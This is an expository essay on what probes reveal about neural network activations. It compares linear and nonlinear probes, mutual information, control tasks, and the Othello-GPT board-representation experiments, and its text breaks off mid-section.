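# Linear readability as evidence of what a neural network has computed

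## Probes, information and the question at issue

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of numerical steps. People can't tell what the intermediate numbers represent just by looking at them, and probing is one of the main methods for finding out. A researcher picks a fact about the input, such as whether a word is a noun or which piece is on a given square of a game board, and trains a small separate model, called a probe, to predict that fact from the network's internal numbers alone. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the fact is in some sense present inside the network.

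Researchers disagree about what a successful probe shows. Many count it as evidence that the network has worked out the fact only if the probe is linear, meaning roughly that it can weight and add the numbers it reads but not combine them in more complex ways. They worry that a more powerful probe could work out the fact by itself. Others reject this restriction, and some want a different kind of test. The dispute involves a few ideas from statistics and information theory, and an example with only four possible inputs can show most of the issues.

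### Activations and probes

Networks consist of layers. In the simplest design, described in Grosse's *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a simple nonlinear function φ to each result, so its output is φ(Wx + b). A common choice of φ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The nonlinear function allows a large enough network to approximate any function. Without it, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer, because a product of matrices is another matrix.

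The numbers a layer produces for a given input are the network's activations at that layer, also called its representation of that input. They form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each of the layer's outputs.

In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov describes the usual procedure. The researcher runs a trained network on inputs whose labels for the chosen property are already known and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then trains a probe to predict the labels from those activations, keeping the network's weights frozen. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, because they take a reading at each layer without changing the network.

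A probe's score counts only on held-out data, meaning examples not used to train it. A probe with enough adjustable weights can memorise its training examples, whatever the activations contain. Alain and Bengio point out that very large models can fit even random labels on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and that a probe that did the same would measure nothing.

Even a held-out score needs a baseline for comparison. Belinkov lists the usual ones, including always guessing the most common label and training the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. Probes can do well even on random weights. When Alain and Bengio attached linear probes to an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the error rate still fell from 8% to 2% through the random layers.

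Probes can be linear or nonlinear. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible label, adds a constant to each sum, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities with a softmax. For activations h, this is softmax(Wh + b). With two labels, this is equivalent to comparing a single weighted sum to a threshold, so the probe divides the space of activations in two with a flat boundary. A nonlinear probe has hidden layers or multiplies activations together, so it can combine features before scoring the labels. The simplest nonlinear probe in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) has one hidden layer and computes softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)), where g is the ReLU.

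The extra power sometimes makes almost no difference. On activations from the language model ELMo, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe identified the part of speech of English words with 97.2% accuracy, and their one-hidden-layer probe did so with 97.3%. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a large gap between linear and nonlinear probes as a sign that the network encodes the property nonlinearly.

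A property is linearly readable when a linear probe predicts it on held-out data. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) require that some choice of weights W and bias b bring the probe's average error below a tolerance fixed in advance. They stress that a claim of linear readability is meaningless unless it specifies the network, layer, property and set of inputs. The wording of the property can determine whether it is linearly readable. For example, in a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes did far better at "mine or yours" than at "black or white".

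### Entropy, mutual information and invertible functions

"How much do the activations say about the property?" sounds like a question for information theory, and information theory has a precise answer to it. Write T for the property and p(t) for the probability that it takes the value t. The entropy of T is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t),

with the sum running over all values. It measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, put the entropy of English part-of-speech tags at 3.61 bits. There are 16 tags in their data, so the figure would be 4 bits if all were equally common.

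Now let R stand for the activations. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the uncertainty about T that remains, on average, for someone who knows R. The mutual information is the difference:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

The mutual information between R and T is zero exactly when they are independent, and it reaches H(T) when R determines T. Its definition uses only probabilities and puts no limit on the computation needed to get from R to T, so information about a property counts in full even if calculating that property from the activations would take a century.

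Mutual information obeys a theorem called the data processing inequality. For any function f,

I(T; f(R)) ≤ I(T; R).

Anyone who has R can compute f(R), so f(R) cannot support a better prediction than R does. Xie, in a lecture on information theory, summarizes the theorem as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". A feed-forward network applies one function after another to its input, so no layer can contain more information about any property of the input than the layer before it.

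For an invertible function the inequality becomes an equality. Suppose f has an inverse f⁻¹, so that f⁻¹(f(R)) = R. Applying the theorem twice gives

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; f(R)) ≥ I(T; f⁻¹(f(R))) = I(T; R).

The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so every term in it is equal. Rearranging data reversibly therefore doesn't change the amount of information it contains. *Beyond Normal* (2023) proves the corresponding result for continuous variables and continuous one-to-one functions. Pimentel and colleagues apply the short argument to language models and conclude that the activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself.

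Linear probes can predict what a photograph shows more accurately from later layers of a network, even though information about its content can only fall or stay level along the way. Alain and Bengio trained linear probes on this task at successive depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier. The error rate on validation images fell at almost every step, from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. The trend is probably somewhat exaggerated, because they first pooled each channel of activations over the whole image, which left the early probes with fewer numbers to work from.

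Alain and Bengio argue that networks make information convenient to use, and that mutual information does not measure this convenience. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion, presented once as raw hexadecimal code and once as a picture. The code contains at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture would help someone decide quickly whether to run.

### Two bits and their difference

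A much smaller case shows the same thing with nothing hidden. Take two independent fair bits, a and b, each 0 or 1 with probability one half, and let the activations be the pair (a, b). The property is whether a differs from b. Logicians call this function exclusive-or; write it y, with y = 1 when the bits differ and y = 0 when they match. The four equally likely cases sit at the corners of a square:

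```
 b
 1 |  ● differs        ○ same
   |
   |
 0 |  ○ same           ● differs
   +-----------------------------
      0                1        a
```

Since y is 1 in half the cases, its entropy is 1 bit. The pair (a, b) determines y, so the mutual information between the pair and y is also 1 bit. Neither coordinate alone gives any information about y. If a is 0, y equals b, and if a is 1, y is the opposite of b, but in both cases y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

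A linear probe cannot separate pairs of bits that differ from pairs that are the same. In two dimensions, a linear classifier draws a straight line and gives one answer on each side. Grosse proves in *Linear Classification* that no line classifies all four pairs correctly. Each side of a line is convex, so if two points lie on one side, the whole segment between them does too. A correct line would therefore have to put the segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0) on the "differs" side and the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1) on the "same" side. But the two segments cross at (½, ½), which cannot be on both sides.

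The linear rule "answer 'differs' if a + b is at least ½" is right at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) and wrong only at (1, 1). The argument above rules out getting all four right, so 75% is the best that any linear classifier can do. *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)* (Cinar and Gaussier, 2017) counts 16 ways of assigning two labels to the four corners, and a line can separate the classes in 14 of them. The two exceptions are exclusive-or and exclusive-or with the labels swapped.

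A trained linear probe may not even reach 75%. *Deep Feed Forward Networks* shows in a worked exercise that fitting a linear function to the four points by least squares gives both bits a weight of zero and a constant of 0.5, so the output is 0.5 everywhere. A linear probe with a softmax, trained as usual to minimise the cross-entropy between its predicted probabilities and the true labels, also assigns probability one half to each answer in all four cases, so the whole bit of uncertainty remains.

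Now add one coordinate, the product ab, which is 1 only when both bits are 1.

| a | b | ab | a + b − 2ab | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column matches the fifth. Exclusive-or equals a + b − 2ab, a weighted sum of the three coordinates, so a linear probe with weights 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of ½ gets every case right. In *Linear separability and feature design*, Fleuret describes how three of the plotted points stay where they were while the fourth moves up off the page to (1, 1, 1), so a flat plane can now separate the two classes.

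The step from (a, b) to (a, b, ab) is invertible, because deleting the last number undoes it. The mutual information with y therefore stays at 1 bit, but the accuracy of the best linear classifier rises from 75% to 100%.

Researchers call an encoding explicit if the property can be obtained from it with little or no further computation, as with the three coordinates here. They call it implicit if it determines the property but yields it only after further computation, as with the bare pair. "Little" is vague, and much of the disagreement between the positions is over how to make it exact. The linear criterion sets one possible boundary by counting a weighted sum as "little" and a multiplication as "too much".

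### Did the network do it, or the probe?

A nonlinear probe on the bare pair (a, b) can succeed with two hidden units. One computes ReLU(a + b), the other computes ReLU(a + b − 1), and the probe outputs the first minus twice the second. The output is 0 when both bits are 0, 1 when exactly one bit is 1, and 2 − 2 = 0 when both are 1. The probe is right in every case, as is the linear probe on the three coordinates, so someone who saw only the two scores could not tell which came from the bare pair and which from the three coordinates.

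But (a, b) could be the network's input, copied forward unchanged. In that case the network has done nothing to compute exclusive-or, and the probe alone compared the two bits. Hewitt and Liang ask whether a probe's high score on a linguistic task means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or just that the probe has learned the task. They add that if the representation loses no information, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) repeats the warning for probes that can approximate any function, and gives it as one reason linear probes are so common, since it is hard to mistake a linear probe for a large network that solves the task on its own.

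Real networks produce the same ambiguity. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) examines networks that model matter at the level of atoms. The experiment subtracted from their activations everything that a linear function of chemical composition could predict, then tested whether probes could still recover the average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. Probes were scored by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the mean. Ridge regression, a linear method, scored about −0.003, while gradient-boosted trees, a strong nonlinear method, scored between 0.68 and 0.95 on the same adjusted activations.

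According to the paper, the trees rebuilt the missing quantity from nonlinear traces of the composition, so nonlinear probes give inflated results in experiments of this kind. That seems fair if the aim is to measure what is linearly accessible. But the same figures show that most of the information about atomic mass survived the subtraction, so the linear probe would have misled a researcher who wanted to know whether the activations still contained it. The experiment alone cannot settle whether the right thing to measure was linear accessibility or the presence of the information.

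Some researchers avoid the problem by checking that linear and nonlinear probes lead to the same conclusions. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes raised accuracy but left the findings unchanged, including the layers at which accuracy rose and fell. This agreement supports comparisons between layers or between models. It is much weaker evidence of what the network itself has computed, because a probe that did the same share of the computation at every layer would also leave the pattern unchanged.

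The phrase "worked out" is also ambiguous. Lee and colleagues separate two claims that researchers often conflate. The formation claim is that, by a certain layer, the network has put the property into a linearly readable form. The use claim is that later layers rely on that form to produce the output. The first can be true without the second, since a probe trained after the fact has no connection to what the rest of the network does with its activations.

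Researchers give five main answers to the question of what a successful probe shows. The most widespread is that linear readability is the right criterion, because a linear probe can do so little that its success must be due mostly to the network. Pimentel and colleagues reply that a probe is an instrument for estimating mutual information, that learning the task and finding the structure are the same thing, and that one should therefore use the strongest probe available. A third position replaces mutual information with V-information, which counts only the information that a limited set of prediction functions could extract from the activations. Others base the limit on the network itself, and call a property explicit when the components that come next, such as the following layer, could read it directly. A fifth group holds that no decoding result is enough and asks for interventions, in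 which changing the activations during a run alters the output as expected if the network were using the property.

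## The view that linear readability shows what a network has worked out

The idea behind the linear criterion is older than probing. David Marr's *Vision* (1982), a founding book of computational neuroscience, describes a representation as a system for making certain kinds of information explicit, usually while pushing other information into the background. Marr illustrates this with decimal and binary notation, which both identify every number completely but make different properties easy to see. In decimal, 1,000 is easy to recognize as a power of ten, but recognizing 1,024 as a power of two takes some arithmetic. In binary, 1,024 is a one followed by ten zeros, so it is obviously a power of two, but powers of ten are harder to recognize.

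David Kirsh's "When Is Information Explicitly Represented?" (1990) argued that information is explicit to the extent that a system can quickly retrieve and use it, however the stored symbols look to an outsider. On this account, the same record can be explicit for one system and implicit for another. The linear criterion limits the computation needed to retrieve information to one weighted sum.

### Untangling in the brain

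Neuroscientists faced the problem of overly powerful decoders before machine learning researchers did. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) explain in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* that neuroscientists call it "decoding from the retina". Everything the brain's visual areas receive comes through the retina, so a strong enough decoder could in principle use the retina alone to identify the object a person is looking at, but nobody concludes from this that the retina recognises objects.

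DiCarlo and Cox (2007) described how the rest of the visual system makes objects easier to tell apart. A single object produces many different retinal patterns as it moves, turns or is lit differently, and the patterns from different objects are tangled together like crumpled sheets of paper. In their account, each visual area flattens the sheets a little and pulls them apart, until a flat boundary can separate one object from another. This untangling, as they called it, adds no information, but it produces the linear separability that a linear probe detects.

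Many neuroscientists therefore use only linear decoders. Ivanova and colleagues cite Kriegeskorte among those who argue that a linear decoder comes closest to what a downstream brain region could read. They accept this as a reasonable approximation for many purposes but point out that real neurons and network layers also compute nonlinearly.

One experiment measured both total information and linearly readable information. Macaques viewed a series of images and had to indicate when a target image appeared among distractors, while researchers recorded from neurons in inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway, and in perirhinal cortex, which receives signals from it. Whether an image is the target depends on what the animal is looking for, so the brain has to combine that with what the animal sees.

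*The Neural Mechanisms Underlying Visual Target Search* reports that inferotemporal and perirhinal cortex contained equal amounts of information about whether the target was in view, but that more of it was linearly separable in perirhinal cortex. The information also appeared earlier in inferotemporal cortex. Both findings would be expected if perirhinal cortex reformats signals it receives from inferotemporal cortex.

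Pagan, Simoncelli and Rust, in *Maximum Variance Differentiation (MVD) explains the transformation from IT to Perirhinal cortex*, proposed a way it could do so. Their model takes weighted sums of the inferotemporal responses, squares them, and takes weighted sums of the results. Squaring helps when two classes have the same average but a different spread. Suppose a weighted sum is −3 or +3 when the target is in view, and −1 or +1 when it isn't. Both classes average zero, and no single threshold separates them. After squaring, the values are 9 and 1, so a threshold of 5 separates them.

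The same recipe computes the exclusive-or of two bits. A bit equals its own square, so

(a − b)² = a² − 2ab + b² = a + b − 2ab,

which is the formula for exclusive-or. Looking for a target is a problem of this kind. If there are only two possible images, the target is in view when the image shown and the image sought are the same, which is exclusive-or with the labels swapped.

A linear decoder applied to this model's output performed as well as one applied to the perirhinal recordings. It performed almost as well as an ideal observer of the inferotemporal responses, and far better than a linear decoder applied directly to those responses. One simple nonlinear step is therefore enough to account for the difference between the two areas, although the model's fit doesn't prove that perirhinal neurons compute squares.

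The difference was one of degree. Pagan and colleagues began their fitting procedure by removing the part of the inferotemporal signal that a linear decoder could use. In *Inferotemporal cortex multiplexes behaviorally-relevant target match signals and visual representations*, Roth and Rust (2018) found linearly separable information about the target in inferotemporal cortex itself, using a task where the objects varied in position, size and background.

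### How layers change the form of information

Alain and Bengio made the corresponding argument for artificial networks. They found that error rates fell smoothly across the layers of ResNet-50 and Inception v3, both image classifiers. Since no layer can add information, they argued, the layers must be changing its form.

A linear probe placed after a purely linear layer can do no better than one placed before it, because stacked linear layers are equivalent to a single linear layer. So when a well-trained linear probe does better after a layer than before it, something nonlinear in between must be responsible. In Alain and Bengio's small network for handwritten digits, the biggest improvement before training came at the first ReLU. The weights were still random then, so a nonlinear step can help a probe without the network having learned it.

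Alain and Bengio also explain why information in a trained classifier should become linearly readable. The last layer is a linear classifier, so training pushes the layer before it to make the classes linearly separable. The training objective doesn't require separability in earlier layers, and they regard its steady growth through the network as a by-product that needs more investigation.

They used this behaviour to diagnose a faulty network. It had 128 layers, too many to train normally, and a shortcut connection that let the input bypass the first half. With the shortcut, the network learned to classify digits. Linear probes showed that the first half had remained useless, which the network's final error could not have revealed. The weights in that half weren't zero, but no useful signal was passing through it.

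Linear probes also have a practical advantage. Training one with a softmax and cross-entropy is a convex problem, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. A poor score is then more likely to reflect the activations than a failure of training. Alain and Bengio say that several people suggested multi-layer probes, and that losing convexity was one reason they held back.

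### The argument step by step

The case for linear probes combines facts about design with claims that only experiments can settle:

1. A linear probe can weight and add activations, but it cannot multiply them together or otherwise combine them into new features. This is true by definition.
2. If a property is not linearly readable from the input but is linearly readable at some layer, the network has carried out the nonlinear part of the work by that layer. This follows from the first step. Whether a given property meets both conditions is an empirical question.
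3. Units in the next layer begin by taking weighted sums of the activations. This is a fact about how people build these networks.
4. A linearly readable property is therefore already in a form that the next layer can take in directly. This follows from the previous steps.
5. Networks generally keep the properties they have computed in this form. This is an empirical claim, and a much broader one than any single experiment can establish.

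The fifth claim is a version of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. To read such a feature, a probe only has to measure how far the activations extend in that direction. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, calls representing features this way natural for networks, since they consist mostly of matrix multiplications with some nonlinear functions in between. Nanda argues that if networks do work this way, any feature a linear probe can find is one the network has already computed.

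If a linear probe succeeds, that supports the conclusion that the network has done the nonlinear work, even if the network stores some other properties nonlinearly. Researchers who treat linear readability as necessary as well as sufficient also conclude from a probe's failure that the network hasn't computed the property. For that they need the fifth claim, that networks keep what they compute in linear form, which is the hardest to defend.

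In Lee and colleagues' terms, the argument supports a claim about formation, not about use. The next layer's units also apply a nonlinear function to their weighted sums, so the layer can compute more than a weighted sum.

In an idealized thought experiment, a network receives a picture of two digits with a multiplication sign between them and has to draw the product. Its early activations contain little more than pixels. By the middle layers, it has identified both digits but hasn't multiplied them. A linear probe for either digit succeeds there, but a linear probe for the product does badly. A nonlinear probe for the product may already do well, because it can multiply the digits itself. The linear probe for the product does well only after the network has done the multiplication. A researcher looking for the layer where that happens would therefore find it with the linear probe but pick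 too early a layer with the nonlinear one.

The choice of multiplication matters because a linear probe could produce the sum of the digits as soon as the network had identified them. If the task were addition, the researcher would be misled in the same way.

### The Othello experiments

The best-known test of these ideas uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times in a game, so working out the position on the board from a list of moves is laborious.

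Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves. It is an eight-layer transformer, the design used in most language models, with 512 activations per move at each layer. Given the sequence of squares played so far, it had to predict a legal next move. The researchers never gave it the rules or showed it a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

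Memorisation could not explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another copy of the network without any of the games that began with one of them. The copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be right about 53% of the time. The linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer of the trained network. On a network with random weights their lowest error was 26.7%, so training seemed to have made little difference to what a linear probe could read. Probes with one hidden layer, however, got only 1.7% of squares wrong at the best layer of the trained network, but at least 25.4% at every layer of the random one.

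The network had not worked out the board by the linear criterion. But the nonlinear probes could not have computed the board entirely by themselves, or they would also have succeeded on the random network. When Li and colleagues used the nonlinear probes to edit the activations, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. They concluded that the network did represent the board, in a form that appeared "nonlinear in an essential way".

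Nanda saw two possible explanations. Either the network used a nonlinear code, or it stored some simpler features linearly and the probe computed the colours from them. Nanda thought the second more likely, and found a clue in neurons that were active on every other move. On odd-numbered moves, when black is to play, one neuron in layer 5 responded when square D1 was white and E2 was black. On even-numbered moves, it responded when D1 was black and E2 was white. In both cases, D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds a disc of the player about to move.

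Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore trained a linear probe to label each square as mine, yours or empty instead of black, white or empty. "Mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is. They used the same network that Li and colleagues had trained on random games. They trained the probe on up to 3.5 million games and tested it on 1,000 others. Each probe labelled the following percentages of squares correctly.

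| Layer | Linear: black, white, empty | Nonlinear: black, white, empty | Linear: mine, yours, empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

The linear probe with the new labels did better at every layer than the nonlinear probe with the old labels. For comparison, guessing the most likely colour for each square at each point in the game was right 61.8% of the time.

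The comparison with an untrained network is less satisfactory. Nanda and colleagues report a score of at most 37% for a linear probe on random weights. That is well below what guessing achieves, so it probably understates what a linear probe could get from an untrained network. Li and colleagues' corresponding probe scored about 73%, but its labels were black, white and empty rather than mine, yours and empty. The strong early scores for mine or yours therefore lack a good baseline. The steady rise from there to 99.6% is better evidence that the trained layers were doing something.

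### Colour as an exclusive-or

Converting one set of labels into the other requires an operation that a linear probe cannot perform. For a square with a disc on it, let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move, and let t be 1 if that player is white.

| m | t | Meaning | Is the disc black? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | opponent's disc, black to move | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | opponent's disc, white to move | 1 |
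| 1 | 0 | own disc, black to move | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | own disc, white to move | 0 |

The disc is black exactly when m and t differ. If the activations represent m and t as separate directions and contain no other information about colour, a linear probe cannot recover the colour, but a probe with two hidden units can. Nanda suggested that the original nonlinear probe had learned to compute colour this way, but labelled this as speculation.

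The figures fit this view well. A linear probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be right on the 53% of squares that are empty and on about half of the remaining 47%, or roughly 76% in all. The linear probes for black and white scored about 75% in one study and at most 79.6% in the other. In the table above, their score hardly changes with depth, while the mine-or-yours probe keeps improving. This would be expected if the network refined its representation of the board at each layer but never converted it to black and white in a form that a linear probe could read.

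Nanda found further evidence for this by training one linear probe only on moves where black was to play and another only on moves where white was. Each probe distinguished black from white almost perfectly, but their directions were nearly opposite. When the player to move is always black, "black" and "mine" are the same label. Over a whole game, the direction for black reverses every turn, so a single linear probe has to average over the reversals.

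A measurement of mutual information would show none of this, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "mine" to a colour or a colour to "mine", and the turn follows from the number of moves played (except on the rare occasions when a player has to pass). Neither description is simpler in itself. A network that stored colours as directions would have produced the opposite results, with a nonlinear probe needed for mine or yours. The linear probe results therefore reflect how this particular network stores the board.

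This makes sense because the rules treat the two players alike. If every disc on the board changes colour, a legal move for black becomes a legal move for white. A network that represents discs as "mine" and "yours" can therefore use the same computation on every turn.

### What a linear direction makes possible

Once Nanda and colleagues had found linear directions, they could look for the parts of the network that produced them. Each component of a transformer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. A weighted sum of that vector's entries therefore splits exactly into one contribution from each component, so a researcher can see which components moved the activations along a given direction. The output of a nonlinear probe generally can't be split exactly in this way.

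Nanda and colleagues' analysis of empty squares shows how this works. A square is empty if nobody has played on it, so the network only has to pass on the list of past moves. Attention heads can do this because they carry information from earlier moves to later ones. A linear probe could tell empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before the first layer of attention heads and 98.9% immediately after it. Nanda and colleagues then calculated, from the network's weights alone, what those heads write when a move is played. This output pointed almost directly away from the probe's "empty" direction, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862, where −1 would mean exactly opposite.

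This is stronger evidence than a probe score alone, because the probe located a change at a particular step and the mechanism that would cause it was independently visible in the weights at that step. However, Li and colleagues note that whether a square is occupied is already a linear function of the full sequence of moves. The heads gathered the moves into one place, but they didn't have to compute anything nonlinear to make emptiness readable.

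Nanda and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that a linear probe could identify the discs that had changed colour on the latest move. Its F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) rose from about 75 to 97 out of 100 through the layers. A program that updated the board one move at a time would need this information, but this transformer can't do that for a whole game, because it has only eight layers and a game has up to 60 moves. The finding was a hint about how the network computes the board instead.

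### How much the Othello case supports the view

The Othello work was a fairly good test of the linear representation hypothesis, because the answer was in doubt beforehand. Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both the original and later studies, had thought the representation was truly nonlinear. Nanda reports that Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, had predicted in an earlier discussion that the nonlinear probe was doing its own computation on top of a linear representation, and this prediction turned out to be right.

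Later work supports parts of this picture. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that Othello networks can encode the board linearly, and that in deeper networks the encoding becomes more linear from layer to layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. This is evidence that very different networks keep track of the board, but weaker evidence about the form in which they encode it.

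The case also counts against relying on linear probes alone. The first linear probes had 20.4% error on the trained network, barely better than the 26.7% on an untrained one. Anyone applying the criterion strictly would have concluded that Othello-GPT wasn't tracking the board. The nonlinear probe's success was probably misleading about the form of the information, but it correctly indicated that the network had done most of the computation, and it led researchers to look for better labels.

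A failed linear probe has at least two explanations. The network may not have computed the property, or the researcher may have chosen a description that the network doesn't use. Nanda and colleagues warn about projecting human preconceptions onto networks, and give an example where the right description is unclear. Suppose a network that calculates gravitational forces contains a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. A researcher could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, or could equally call it a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses. If researchers can redescribe a property until a linear probe succeeds, the claim that networks store everything linearly becomes very hard to refute.

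Lee and colleagues make this objection to much of the literature. They counted 11 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify linear tools, without testing it for the network and property they study. Researchers who try only linear probes will not find out whether a nonlinear probe would have done better. The survey by Lee and colleagues also lists trained networks that encode some properties nonlinearly, such as days of the week arranged in a circle, so the fifth step of the argument cannot hold for every property.

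No one has a settled explanation of why this view holds as often as it does. One suggestion is that networks tend to rely on information that takes little computation to retrieve, which is close to Kirsh's idea of explicitness, but Lee and colleagues call it largely speculative. Alain and Bengio's explanation, that training pushes the last layer towards linear separability, works well for image classifiers. In language models, however, linear probes for properties such as sentiment and political perspective tend to do best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end. If pressure from a linear output layer were the explanation, probes should do better towards the end, at least for properties that the output depends on directly.

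## The view that a probe measures total information and should be as strong as possible

People who prefer linear probes worry that a stronger probe might compute the property on its own. Hewitt and Liang tried to measure that danger for each kind of probe. A year later, Pimentel and colleagues replied that the danger doesn't exist and that researchers should always use the best probe they can train. The inequality behind their reply is correct, but another result in the same paper removes most of the reason for probing.

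### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang gave each probe a second, meaningless task, which they call a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 real ones, in about the proportions in which the real tags occur. Each word kept its tag in every sentence, so "cat" might always be a verb and "quickly" always a preposition. Because grammar doesn't help with this task, a probe can succeed only by recognising individual words from their activations and memorising their tags. It has to guess the tag of any word that wasn't in its training data.

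A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are the percentages for the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 weighted sums | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

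With default settings, the nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real task, tagging, and by 21.6 points on the meaningless one. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the nonlinear probe's small advantage in tagging may come from its own capacity. Shrinking either probe barely reduced its tagging accuracy, so the default probes were much bigger than they needed to be. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it didn't reliably make the nonlinear ones more selective.

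The two probes also made different mistakes. The nonlinear probe often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang guess that it found one sign that the word was a name and another that it was plural, and combined them into the wrong label. A linear probe is less able to combine signs in this way.

Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0 on the first). One explanation is that the identity of a word is easier to read from the first layer, and the probe used it as a shortcut to the part of speech.

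None of this gives a rule for choosing a probe. Hewitt and Liang also tested probes on finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. A probe with one hidden layer got 92.3% right, while a bilinear probe, the closest counterpart to a linear one for pairs of words, got 89.0%. But the nonlinear probe did 0.7 points better on the control task than on the real one, giving it a selectivity of −0.7. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher might still prefer it, because the simpler probe seems unable to extract some information about sentence structure.

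Control tasks remain a standard precaution. A survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), presents them as the baseline for a probe's accuracy. Researchers also adapt them to other shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a patch of activations transplanted from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patches from earlier steps succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting the step. One set of control probes therefore trained on labels shuffled among activations from the same step, and all 50 main probes outperformed their controls.

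### Why a better probe gives a better estimate

Pimentel and colleagues argue that if the aim of probing is to find out how much the activations R reveal about a property T, the natural quantity to measure is the mutual information I(T; R). Researchers can't calculate it directly because they don't know the true probability p(t | r) of each label given the activations. But a probe provides its own probabilities, q(t | r), and researchers can measure its cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ q(t | r) over examples with known labels.

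For any single example,

−log₂ q(t | r) = −log₂ p(t | r) + log₂ [p(t | r) / q(t | r)].

Averaging both sides over the true distribution gives

H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q).

The left side is the probe's cross-entropy. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over activations, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative. Since the logarithm is concave, for any given activations

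KL(p ‖ q) = −Σ p log₂(q/p) ≥ −log₂ Σ p(q/p) ≥ 0,

where the last step holds because the probabilities q add up to at most 1. A probe's cross-entropy is therefore at least the true conditional entropy, and

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a probe with lower cross-entropy gives a tighter one. For example, the uncertainty about English part-of-speech tags is 3.61 bits. Pimentel and colleagues' probe on the language model BERT reduced it to 0.23 bits, so by this estimate BERT's activations carry at least 3.38 bits of information about the tags.

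The two-bit example shows how loose the bound can be. The best linear probe on the pair (a, b) removes none of the 1 bit of uncertainty, so its bound on the mutual information is zero, which is valid but uninformative. A probe with two hidden units can bring its cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero, so its bound approaches the true value of 1 bit.

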